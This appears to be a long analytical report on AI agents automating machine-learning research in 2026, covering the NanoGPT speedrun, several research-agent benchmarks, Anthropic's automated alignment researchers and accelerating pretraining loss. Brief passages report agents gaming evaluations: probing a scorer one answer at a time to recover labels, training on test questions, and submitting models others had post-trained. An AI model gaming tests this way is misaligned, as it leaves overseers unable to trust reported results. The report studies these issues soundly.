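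Jordan concedes that some of the contest's other tricks probably won't scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as logit softcapping, which limits how extreme a model's scores for the next token can be. Training a model with 1.5 billion weights cost $233 with the October 2024 recipe, compared with $576 for Karpathy's baseline, a 2.5-fold saving. On the small model, the same month's recipe was about 3.5 times as fast as the baseline. Most of the benefit carried over to a model 12 times larger, but leading models are hundreds of times larger again. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that small changes add little at scale is another reason not to treat the 31× speedup as a measure of progress at the frontier.

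### Records credited to agents

By April 2026, the official history credited four records jointly to an AI agent and a person. Hiverge's agent made training across several chips more efficient, and agents from Intology and Aster Lab improved low-level chip code. Station, from Dualverse AI, changed the learning-rate schedule and started training on shorter sequences. It also found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

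METR graded all four as shallow or moderate, and none as invented. This is weak evidence that agents lack deep ideas, because if a third of recent records are inventions, four records chosen at random would include none about 20% of the time. Nobody has published how many attempts the agents made, how much compute they used or how closely people directed them. The list of records also omits human entrants' failed attempts, so we can't calculate a success rate for agents or humans.

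Agents have set records since then. According to a June post listed in Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026), an AI-driven project by the company Recursive cut the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, or about 3%. METR has not graded this result.

### Could agents rebuild what people had done?

Researchers at Meta turned the contest into a controlled test of a more basic skill. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave agents the code for one record and asked them to match the next. There were 19 such tasks. Agents worked either without help or with hints, which ranged from pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English) to a short imitation of a research paper. The score was the fraction of the human gain that the agent recovered:

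(t₁ − t′) / (t₁ − t₂)

where t₁ is the starting record's time, t₂ is the next record's and t′ is the agent's. For Muon, where people went from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, an agent that reached 30.1 minutes would have scored 20%.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the gain on average. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered about 40% with pseudocode and 46% with all three kinds of hint. When it had to build on its own earlier code, it recovered about 60% of the first gain, 20% of the second and none of the third. These agents struggled to implement ideas that people had already explained to them, so a lack of original ideas was hardly their main obstacle.

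The FlexAttention record was especially hard for the models. The tool came out in August 2024, possibly too late for them to have learned about it. o3-mini recovered 10% of the record's gain, and only 6% when Zhao and colleagues gave it an article explaining how to use the tool. The change was largely routine for a skilled person, but an agent without the background knowledge recovered little of the benefit.

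### Searching with and without human ideas

Models improved greatly over the next year, and experimenters began leaving them running for days. The AI company Prime Intellect used a different track of the contest, in which entrants can change only the optimiser and related settings, such as the learning rate and the initial weights. The aim is to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps, however long each step takes.

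Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents, one running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the other Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Over two weeks in spring 2026, they made about 10,000 training runs. The human record at the time was 2,990 steps, while Opus reached 2,930 and GPT-5.5 reached 2,950.

Both agents could read the ideas people posted to the contest and relied on them heavily. A Muon variant called Contra-Muon became a central part of the winning recipe, and Opus found it only because a restart led it to check the latest human submissions. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The company's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or steer an agent away from a method it favoured. Opus repeatedly declared its work finished and stopped.

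The second experiment was much larger. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) reports 153 runs with 18 models, this time without internet access. Agents started from a tuned baseline that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600. An agent's score is the share of that 690-step gap it closed.

| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of gap closed | Best after 24 hours (steps) | Length of run |
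|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 3,010 | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 3,045 | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% | 3,125 | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% | 3,180 | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 3,160 | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 3,234 | 1.1 days |

The final scores overstate Fable 5's lead because its run was the longest, but it was also ahead after 24 hours. Prime Intellect continued only the most promising of several runs for each model, and two runs of the same model typically ended the first day about 54 steps apart. Small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

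None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models found similar ideas, all of which resembled published work, and the best models stood out for how they ran experiments. They repeated borderline tests before rejecting an idea and retested old failures after the recipe had changed. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together. Weaker models sometimes dropped a good idea because of a bug in their own code, as Grok 4.5 did twice with the same useful technique.

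These are real research skills, and they fit the claim that agents can turn computation into progress. Fable 5 closed another 41% of the gap after its first day by continuing to search. But the agents knew that a better method existed, and they had learned about much of the relevant research in training. GPT-5.5 also did better when it could read new human submissions. It got down to 2,950 steps with them in the spring, but only to 3,234 without them in August. Much of that difference may be due to time, since the August run lasted about a day.

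Kimi K3 also tried to improve Muon. Muon's formula leaves the strengths unequal, and Kimi K3 found coefficients that brought them within 0.1% of 1 in an exact calculation. But when it trained a model with the new coefficients, the loss was slightly higher. Muon's designers had likewise found that making the strengths precisely equal hardly mattered. Kimi K3 had noticed a plausible flaw, worked out a fix and tested it properly, as a good researcher would.

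Prime Intellect was surprised by the lack of novelty and couldn't tell whether the contest or the models were responsible. Both explanations are plausible. After two years of work by many people, a narrow contest may have few new optimiser ideas left that show a benefit in a model this small. But people kept finding improvements on the same track, lowering the record from 2,990 steps to 2,600 between the two experiments.

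### What an improvement costs

In July 2026 METR proposed comparing agents with human researchers by their expenditure horizon, the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to make cheap gains early and then slow down, so they achieve more than a human on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it.

METR first had to estimate what human progress costs. Two leading contributors reported spending 142 hours on six records that together gained 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. A language model that estimated effort from the submitted code gave a lower figure, which METR corrected upwards. METR settled on about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. An agent's horizon is therefore the spending *h* at which

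improvement in % = *h* / 2,500

METR gave six models up to $10,000 each and started them from a record of 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026. Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300 and GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 scored zero because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the tests. The final improvements were about 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5, while $10,000 of human work would have produced an improvement of about 4%.

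The dollar figures are rough. If people needed $10,000 for each 1%, the two horizons would rise to $14,400 and $9,400, and if they needed $1,000, both would fall below $200. METR's estimate of human costs leaves out computing and the research behind imported ideas, so it is too low. The agents probably cost more than necessary, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of their bill and METR thinks those experiments used the chips inefficiently.

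The contest's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' work and would have accepted about 70% of their ideas, but thought most of them had little novelty. The maintainer's favorite was a faster way to load training data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying its own timing logs. Opus 4.8 got most of its gain from a shorter schedule that spent a larger share of training on long passages. The maintainer would have rejected other changes that depended on the exact target loss, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of it.

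Opus 4.8's results in the two tests suggest that agents are most useful where many published ideas are still unused. The model cut the number of steps by 8% from Prime Intellect's baseline, which had left many such ideas untried, but cut the time by only 1.5% from a record that people had already improved dozens of times. This is weak evidence at best, because one track measures steps and the other measures time.

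Memory can also inflate agents' results. In earlier trials, METR started agents from a record set in November 2024, and Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one from a later record. METR discarded those trials. It found no sign that any model could recall records set after the March 2026 starting point.

The contributors' accounts suggest that human discovery is also partly a search. They spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Paired head attention, one of the deep ideas, came from working through a list of about 30 candidates over about three days. It took its inventor about 28 hours and gained 3.1%, while the change to the batch size, a moderate idea, took 40 hours and gained 2.0%. One contributor said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records.

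GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants in METR's test, more than 20 times the number on that list. Most were different combinations of the same few settings.

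## Research agents on six open tasks: new methods or recombinations

The NanoGPT speedrun is a narrow contest, and most of the useful ideas for it are already public. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave six agents more scope by setting them to work on six open problems in machine learning. They then compared the agents' methods with published human methods for the same problems. The agents occasionally matched or beat the best human result, but nearly always with designs that reused or recombined human choices.

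### Six tasks and 72 configurations

The researchers collected 327 human reference entries across the six tasks, with papers and any available code. They chose tasks that allow many approaches and whose best human result dated from 2022 or later, so there was probably still room for improvement.

Three of the six agents used Anthropic's Claude Code, one each with Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek 4 Pro and GLM 5.2. The others were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini Flash 3.5, and MLEvolve, an academic system for improving machine learning programs, also with GPT-5.5. Each agent tried each of the six tasks once with access to the human papers and code and once without, for a total of 72 configurations. In each configuration, the agent had 24 hours on a single Nvidia V100, a chip from 2017, and could submit up to ten solutions. After each submission it received a score but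 no information about individual answers.

| Task | Human entries | Best human result | Best agent result | Configurations that matched or beat the human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling bird species apart (accuracy) | 44 | 93.10% | 93.55% | 1 of 12 |
| Labelling emotions in online comments (F1 score) | 24 | 0.5518 | 0.5635 | 8 of 12 |
| Classifying papers in a citation network (accuracy) | 81 | 78.03% | 77.09% | 0 of 12 |
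| Predicting links between proteins (hit rate) | 27 | 76.55% | 64.88% | 0 of 12 |
| Forecasting readings from electrical equipment (error) | 76 | 0.3748 | 0.5047 | 0 of 12 |
| Forecasting weather readings (error) | 75 | 0.2170 | 0.2070 | 1 of 12 |

Ten configurations succeeded, eight of them on the emotion task, where the margins ranged from 0.003 to 0.012. Each agent's result is the best of up to ten scored attempts, so luck may explain the narrowest wins.

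The agents were furthest behind on the protein and electrical tasks, and hardware may be part of the reason. GraphGPT, the leading human method for the protein task, is a transformer pretrained on graphs in general, and an agent with one old chip could do little of that pretraining in a day.

### Measuring how far apart two designs are

One can't tell from a score whether a method is new, so Yang and colleagues built a design space for each task.

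1. Language models read the code of each human method and describe its design.
2. They group operations that do the same job into modules, such as the choice of loss, and list the options people have used for each module.
3. Human experts review the result and send it back for revision until they accept it.
4. Every method then becomes a list with one choice per module. Details such as the learning rate don't count.

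The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ:

d(m₁, m₂) = number of modules where m₁ and m₂ make different choices

An agent's design gets the distance to its nearest human method. Here is an invented example with four modules for identifying birds.

| Module | Human method A | Human method B | Agent's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Convolutional | Vision transformer | Vision transformer |
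| Input | Whole photograph | Close-ups of head and wings | Close-ups of head and wings |
| Loss | Standard | Contrastive | Standard |
| Final prediction | One network | One network | Average of several networks |

The agent's method differs from A in three modules and from B in two, so its distance is 2. The first three choices recombine A and B. The last is new to this small collection, but it fits an existing module, so the researchers would add it to that module's options. They would still count the method as inside the space, because a method is outside only if the modules can't describe it.

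The agents could write any program, and the researchers mapped the results afterwards, so the spaces did not restrict what the agents could do. Zoph and Le's search could only choose from a predefined set of options.

### How close the agents stayed

Of roughly 720 agent designs, 96.8% were inside the human-derived spaces. In 45.3% of cases the design matched a human one exactly, and in another 28.4% it differed from one in a single module. The agents also repeated themselves, with the ten submissions allowed per configuration covering a median of only 3.5 different designs.

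The 96.8% is less informative about originality than it appears, because a conceptual discovery can still fall inside a design space. Suppose someone had built a design space for machine translation in early 2017. One module would probably have been the part that carries information between words, with recurrence and convolution as the options. Self-attention would have been a third option for the same module, so the transformer, though a conceptual discovery, would have counted as inside the space and perhaps only a few modules from its nearest neighbour.

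Among designs inside the spaces, 4.7% of the agents' module choices did not appear in any of the collected human methods, which is a better sign of originality. The share of designs with something new could be larger, because a design can have several modules. If each design had six, up to 28% of designs could contain one new choice. Some of the new choices may be trivial, and the study doesn't grade them.

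New choices were more common in the winning designs, making up 12% of the choices in the best methods from the ten successful configurations. The sample is small and mostly from one task, but it doesn't suggest that success came only from copying. All ten methods also averaged the predictions of several models, a dependable way to gain a little accuracy without a new idea.

None of the 23 designs entirely outside the space ranked in the top quarter for its task. If each had an independent one-in-four chance, this would happen about once in 750 times (0.75²³ ≈ 0.0013), but several may have come from the same run, so their results may not be independent. The strongest evidence against staying close to human methods comes from the weather task, where the agent design that beat the human record differed from every human method in at least three modules.

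How widely an agent explores also depends on the software around the model. Codex and MLEvolve both used GPT-5.5, but MLEvolve explored much more widely, and 57.2% of its designs were at least three modules away from any human method. This didn't improve its results, since the two had the same average rank without the human papers and MLEvolve did worse with them.

### Would people score differently?

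Yang and colleagues don't report how far human methods lie from one another, so the study has no human baseline. They could have rebuilt the space for each human method using only earlier methods, then measured its distance to the nearest one. Many of the 81 entries for the citation network would probably have differed from an earlier method by one module. Without that comparison, the exact matches are evidence that agents reuse designs, but not that they do so more than people. The speedrun's mostly human entrants also relied far more on existing ideas than on new ones.

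In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to train unwanted behaviours out of small language models. As a baseline, they collected 30 ideas for doing this from 28 researchers who had published on the topic. Claude models then searched the literature and scored ideas for novelty from 1 to 100. On sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, the human ideas scored 36 and the agents' winning method scored 39. On power seeking, the scores were 41 and 42.

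By this measure the experts were no more original than the agents. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method shared a core mechanism, training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. But the judges came from the same family as the agents, and the experts had at most eight hours for each idea and no chance to test it. The experts' scores may therefore be weak evidence of what people can do with a year.

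Agents also produced more original methods when Chen and colleagues rejected every proposal that a judge found too predictable. The winners' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66. The unusual methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the tests the agents were optimising. In separate simulated conversations, the unusual method for power seeking worked much better than the ordinary one, while the one for sycophancy worked worse. Some of the rise in novelty is circular, since similar judges filtered the proposals and gave the final scores. Even so, the agents' usual conservatism seems to be partly a habit rather than a fixed limit.

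### Small budgets and unread papers

The short time limit in the six-task study probably encouraged safe choices too. A new method usually needs debugging and tuning before it beats a mature one, and ten submissions in 24 hours leaves 2.4 hours for each. But only the best submission counted in the reported results, so an agent could have submitted one safe design and tried riskier ideas in the other nine. If each risky submission had a 5% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded 37% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.37). More time may not be enough to produce new methods, because some of Prime Intellect's agents worked on the speedrun for days and none produced a fundamentally new one.

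Giving agents the human papers and code did not reliably help either. It improved the result in 20 of 36 comparisons, worsened it in 15 and left one unchanged. A fair coin would produce a split at least that favourable about a quarter of the time. But the agents opened only 5.4% of the references, so the comparisons mostly tested the effect of having papers available, rather than of reading them. The citation task looks like an exception, since five of the six agents did better there with references, by about two to four percentage points.

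MLEvolve had no internet access. The other five agents could search online for existing methods but did so in only 2 of their 60 configurations. They relied instead on what their models had learned in training, which helps explain why their designs resembled well-known ones.

### PostTrainBench: reproducing a laboratory's later training

In the six-task study, agents competed with the best of many specialised methods. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested them on something closer to an AI laboratory's own work: post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Each agent receives one of four small base models, one test to improve on, internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip, but no starter code or training data. The benchmark compares the resulting model with the developer's official assistant version.

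The share of the human gain that an agent recovers is

(agent's score − base score) / (official score − base score)

In March 2026 the average base score was 7.5%, and the official models scored 51.1%. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%, which closed 15.7 points of the 43.6-point gap, or 36%. The scores of 25% to 28% that Clark cited in May would close 40% to 47% of it.

By November the figure was much higher for at least one base model. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised Qwen3-4B's score from 4.52% to 36.48%. The official version scored 44.81%, so GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 79% of the official version's gain over the base model.

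| Test | Opus 4.6, March (four base models) | GPT-5.6 Sol, November (Qwen3-4B only) |
|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 89% | 111% |
| Graduate-level science | 61% | 90% |
| School mathematics | 31% | 88% |
| Health advice | 28% | 93% |
| Programming | 20% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 12% | about 50% |
| Creative writing | 9% | 27% |
| All seven | 36% | 79% |

The columns cover different sets of base models, so not all of the difference is progress. The March figures also overstate what the agent achieved. The base models scored 18.1% without any training when their instructions included a few worked examples, so much of the early gain may have come from learning to answer in the expected format. On the science test, the models Opus 4.6 trained scored 25.5%, about the same as random guessing.

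Agents sometimes beat the official models. One agent trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version. But the agent could sacrifice every other ability to do well on one test, while Google needed a model that was good at many things. The official versions took far more computation, typically thousands of GPU-hours.

A typical run involves sensible engineering with familiar methods. To teach Gemma-3-4B to program, Opus 4.5 found a public dataset, removed examples that resembled the test, and began training on about 203,000 examples. Training timed out after nearly six hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing configuration file, and then trained again on 30,000. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3%. None of this required a new training method, which fits Clark's claim that routine work may be enough.

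Rank and colleagues chose the tests and the limits, and the agents chose the data and methods. Some agents cheated by training on test questions or by submitting a model someone else had already post-trained. A language model checked for both violations, and any run it flagged received only the base model's score.

People have also raised agents' scores by improving the systems around them. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several such systems. One keeps a tree of alternative ways to prepare the data, and another divides the job into explicit stages for planning, training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo generates practice tasks so that a model can learn to do post-training directly, which would replace some of this human design with training.

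### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. One problem is how people could supervise a system more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem by using a weak model to label the training data for a stronger one, a setup called weak-to-strong supervision. The goal is for the strong model to learn the intended task without copying the weak model's mistakes.

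Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on this problem. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (s − s_weak) / (s_ideal − s_weak)

Here s is the strong model's score after learning from the weak one, s_weak is the weak model's own score, and s_ideal is the strong model's score after learning from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

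Spending on the researchers and the agents may have been roughly equal. If both researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human participants, that would be $16,800 before computing costs. But the researchers were tuning old methods, while the agents were free to devise new ones, so the comparison doesn't show how well people would have done if they had tried to invent methods.

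People chose the problem, the data and the metric. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the problem as unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success. People also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools for examining a model's internals or changing the weight of training examples. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and their result was a little under three times the human one (below 0.69). The directions therefore added almost 0.3 to the share of the gap the agents closed, and they took very little human effort.

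More detailed guidance did not work as well. The agents made less progress when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing. They also did much worse when Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance, partly because many of the ideas sounded good but failed in practice.

The winning methods were largely new combinations of known techniques. One that reached 0.93 used a published technique to look for a direction in the strong model's internal activity that separates right answers from wrong ones. It gave more weight to training examples where this signal agreed with the weak model. It then used a standard evolutionary method, making small random changes to the strong model and favouring those that made its answers more confident and less dependent on the order of the options. The researchers had expected several of the agents' successful research directions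 to fail, so combinations of known techniques can still surprise experts.

The gains carried over unevenly. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made programming worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied it poorly, but an agent working with two small models also had no way to learn what would help a large one.

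The agents also exploited the evaluator. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct label. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen this or the other tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught and now consider evaluation design the main bottleneck.

### When human directions stopped helping

Chen and colleagues got a different result on human direction in their follow-up. The 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea performed about as well as the 30 in which agents chose their own direction. Starting five agents from five different human ideas made the search more varied at first, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts, and the agents later settled mostly on one family of methods.

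Unlike in the first experiment, the agents used a newer model and began by surveying the literature, and the problems already had well-known remedies. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one approach from 2023. Such heavy reuse still worked, and across ten unwanted behaviours the leading method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. On the seven behaviours for which people had submitted ideas, the agents' best method took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human one. Since the people couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, this is better evidence of the agents' persistence than of superior judgement.

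The choice of metric still mattered a lot. The researchers normally scored each method on three to five tests and combined the results so that failing any one made the total zero. When they used only one test for resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a document, the winning method closed 70.9% of the remaining gap on that test. On two related tests it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, meaning it made the model worse on the second. People could let the agents choose the method, but a poorly chosen test would have led the agents to a useless result.

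### Is recombination enough?

There is a good case for answering yes. A space with six modules and ten options for each contains a million designs, while people had published only 327 for all six tasks together. Untried combinations can also be more than minor variations. AlphaGo Zero's training loop and Muon were largely combinations of known parts, and agents reached 0.97 on weak-to-strong supervision in much the same way. Agents can test combinations that no researcher would have time to try, and each new human idea multiplies the number available.

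One argument against relying on recombination alone is that some of the largest gains came from methods that weren't among the existing options, most clearly the transformer. In the six-task study, agents rarely tried new methods and did poorly when they did. They also explored only a small part of the space of existing methods, so they weren't getting the full benefit of recombination either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

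Recombining known methods is probably enough to keep improving results for some time when the goal is fixed and the test is trustworthy, and the rise in PostTrainBench scores during 2026 supports this. It is probably not enough to keep producing gains as large as the transformer's. Agents might still find a method that produces such gains, since nothing prevents them from writing one, but they would have to keep testing it after its first results came out worse than those of a well-tuned standard method.

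## Frontier laboratories in 2026: faster progress and its causes

Frontier laboratories use AI agents for their own research, with far bigger budgets than any public test. If agents can turn computation into AI progress, progress at these laboratories should speed up as agents take on more of the work. By some measures it did in 2026. But larger training runs and better human ideas can also speed up progress, and the laboratories keep private much of the evidence that would show how much each cause contributed.

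### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's base models back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most AI techniques use abilities that come from one simple process, training a network to predict a very large body of data. He wants developers to compare their progress by how well their models predict.

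Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The model reads the beginning of a text and gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next, and average over all n tokens:

L = −(1/n) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

A token that the model gave a 40% chance adds 0.92 to the total, and one that it gave a 90% chance adds 0.11. OpenAI measured all its models on the same text from its own codebase and kept that text out of training. Code is easier to predict than web text, so the losses are far below the NanoGPT speedrun's 3.28.

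| Model or level | Loss | Equally likely tokens (e^L) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | 2.1 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

The internal model's figure comes from Liberty Times' *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732* (2026), and the others from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The small differences between these figures add up over a long text. If a model's loss falls by 0.1, the probability it gives to a 100-token passage rises about 22,000-fold (e^(100 × 0.1)).

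Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record of 13 models for METR. They fitted two straight lines, leaving out the internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI would get from 0.732 to the range in the last row in about 2.5 to 4 months at the new rate, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 years at the old rate.

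### Why a slowdown seemed more likely

Scaling laws predict the opposite of what OpenAI's record shows. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve on which the avoidable loss, L − E, is proportional to C^(−α), where C is computation and E is the loss that no model can get below. If C grows by the same factor every year, the avoidable loss shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last.

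The formula also gives a rough idea of how fast OpenAI's effective computation must have grown. Effective computation here means the raw amount multiplied by whatever better methods and data save. If loss falls by s a year, effective computation grows each year by a factor of

g = exp(s / (α(L − E)))

Nobody outside OpenAI knows E for its code. Taking Gundlach and colleagues' α of 0.093 and a loss of 0.9 gives these figures:

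| Assumed floor E | Yearly growth before February 2026 | Yearly growth since |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3-fold | 6.4-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 66-fold |

The value of α comes from small models trained on web text, so the table is only an illustration. Still, the middle column is strikingly low compared with the growth of the industry's largest training runs, which was about fivefold a year over this period before counting any improvement in methods. On either assumption, OpenAI's base models had been improving much more slowly than its spending suggested, and part of the acceleration in 2026 was the end of a stall. How extraordinary the new rate is depends heavily on the floor. Ordinary increases in computation and a modest gain from better methods could produce growth of 6.4-fold a year, but not 66-fold.

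Other accounts of the period support the idea of a stall. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes how little the loss changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but nearly all of the improvement came from later training and the shift to models that reason step by step.

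### Stored-up research, data and AI assistance

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, thinks public information explains most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. A model with the internal name Spud then appeared around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied everything its researchers had learned in the meantime, and then scaled up quickly with computation it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but considers it the explanation to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

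If gw is right, the sudden fall is weak evidence about automated research, because people had done most of the thinking before agents were good enough to help much. The fall would also be temporary, since a laboratory can apply a two-year backlog only once.

Better data could account for another part of the fall. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired each year's public model recipe with every year's public dataset, from 2019 to 2025, and trained small language models on each pairing. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the computation needed for the same test scores by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The oldest and newest recipes both used transformers, so the comparison leaves out the switch from recurrent networks. Patel and Han also warn that larger models may benefit less from careful data selection, and say that better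 recipes were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible.

Their result bears on automation because automated researchers could find many such improvements simply by training models on different selections of data and comparing the scores, an observation they credit to Ryan Greenblatt. Agents with no new ideas about architecture may therefore be able to make a good deal of pretraining progress.

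OpenAI also reports that its programming agent, Codex, contributed to insights about pretraining, according to Huxiu's *留给人类的时间不多了* (2026). But "contributed to insights" could mean anything from finding a bug to proposing a new method, and it is unclear from the statement how much of the fall in loss came from those insights.

Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training computation instead of dates, which would show how much of the fall came from bigger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suggests that companies also train a model with new algorithms at the previous year's scale, since the gains from some algorithms grow with computation. Neither measurement would show whether a person or an agent proposed each change. To find out, a laboratory would need to record who proposed it and how much computation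 it saved.

### Doubts about the measurement

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, because OpenAI admits that the collection of held-out text is small. For several reasons, a real improvement could look more sudden than it was.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the same scheme to divide text into tokens, but GPT-4o used a later one, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this change. If, for example, the newer scheme divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and the loss of an equally good model rises from 0.91 to 0.96. That would hide some of the progress made in 2024 and make the years before the break look too flat, but it would not explain why loss fell so fast afterwards.

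The subject of the test text matters too. Raschka expects some pretraining gains to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training mix. A model trained on more code should predict code better, even if it improves less at everything else. As agents write more of a company's code, the test text may also come to resemble its own models' output, depending on when OpenAI collected it. Both possibilities are guesses, but outsiders can't rule them out without the data.

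Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which provides a partial check. On METR's reading, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This makes it less likely that the acceleration is purely an artefact, and fits the view that much of the sharp bend in OpenAI's curve comes from its earlier stall. METR now puts OpenAI's acceleration at between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

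Broader measures of ability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and METR's own index, show no matching bend at that point. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely moves. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149.

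### METR's assessment of Anthropic

To study the effect of AI assistance more directly, a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined private data on models, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace.

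The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that after October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as they had since March 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

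METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. Its tentative guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace of progress went from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI assistance would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2). At the low end of the range, where the total speed-up is 1.1, the same share implies that AI makes progress less than 8% faster.

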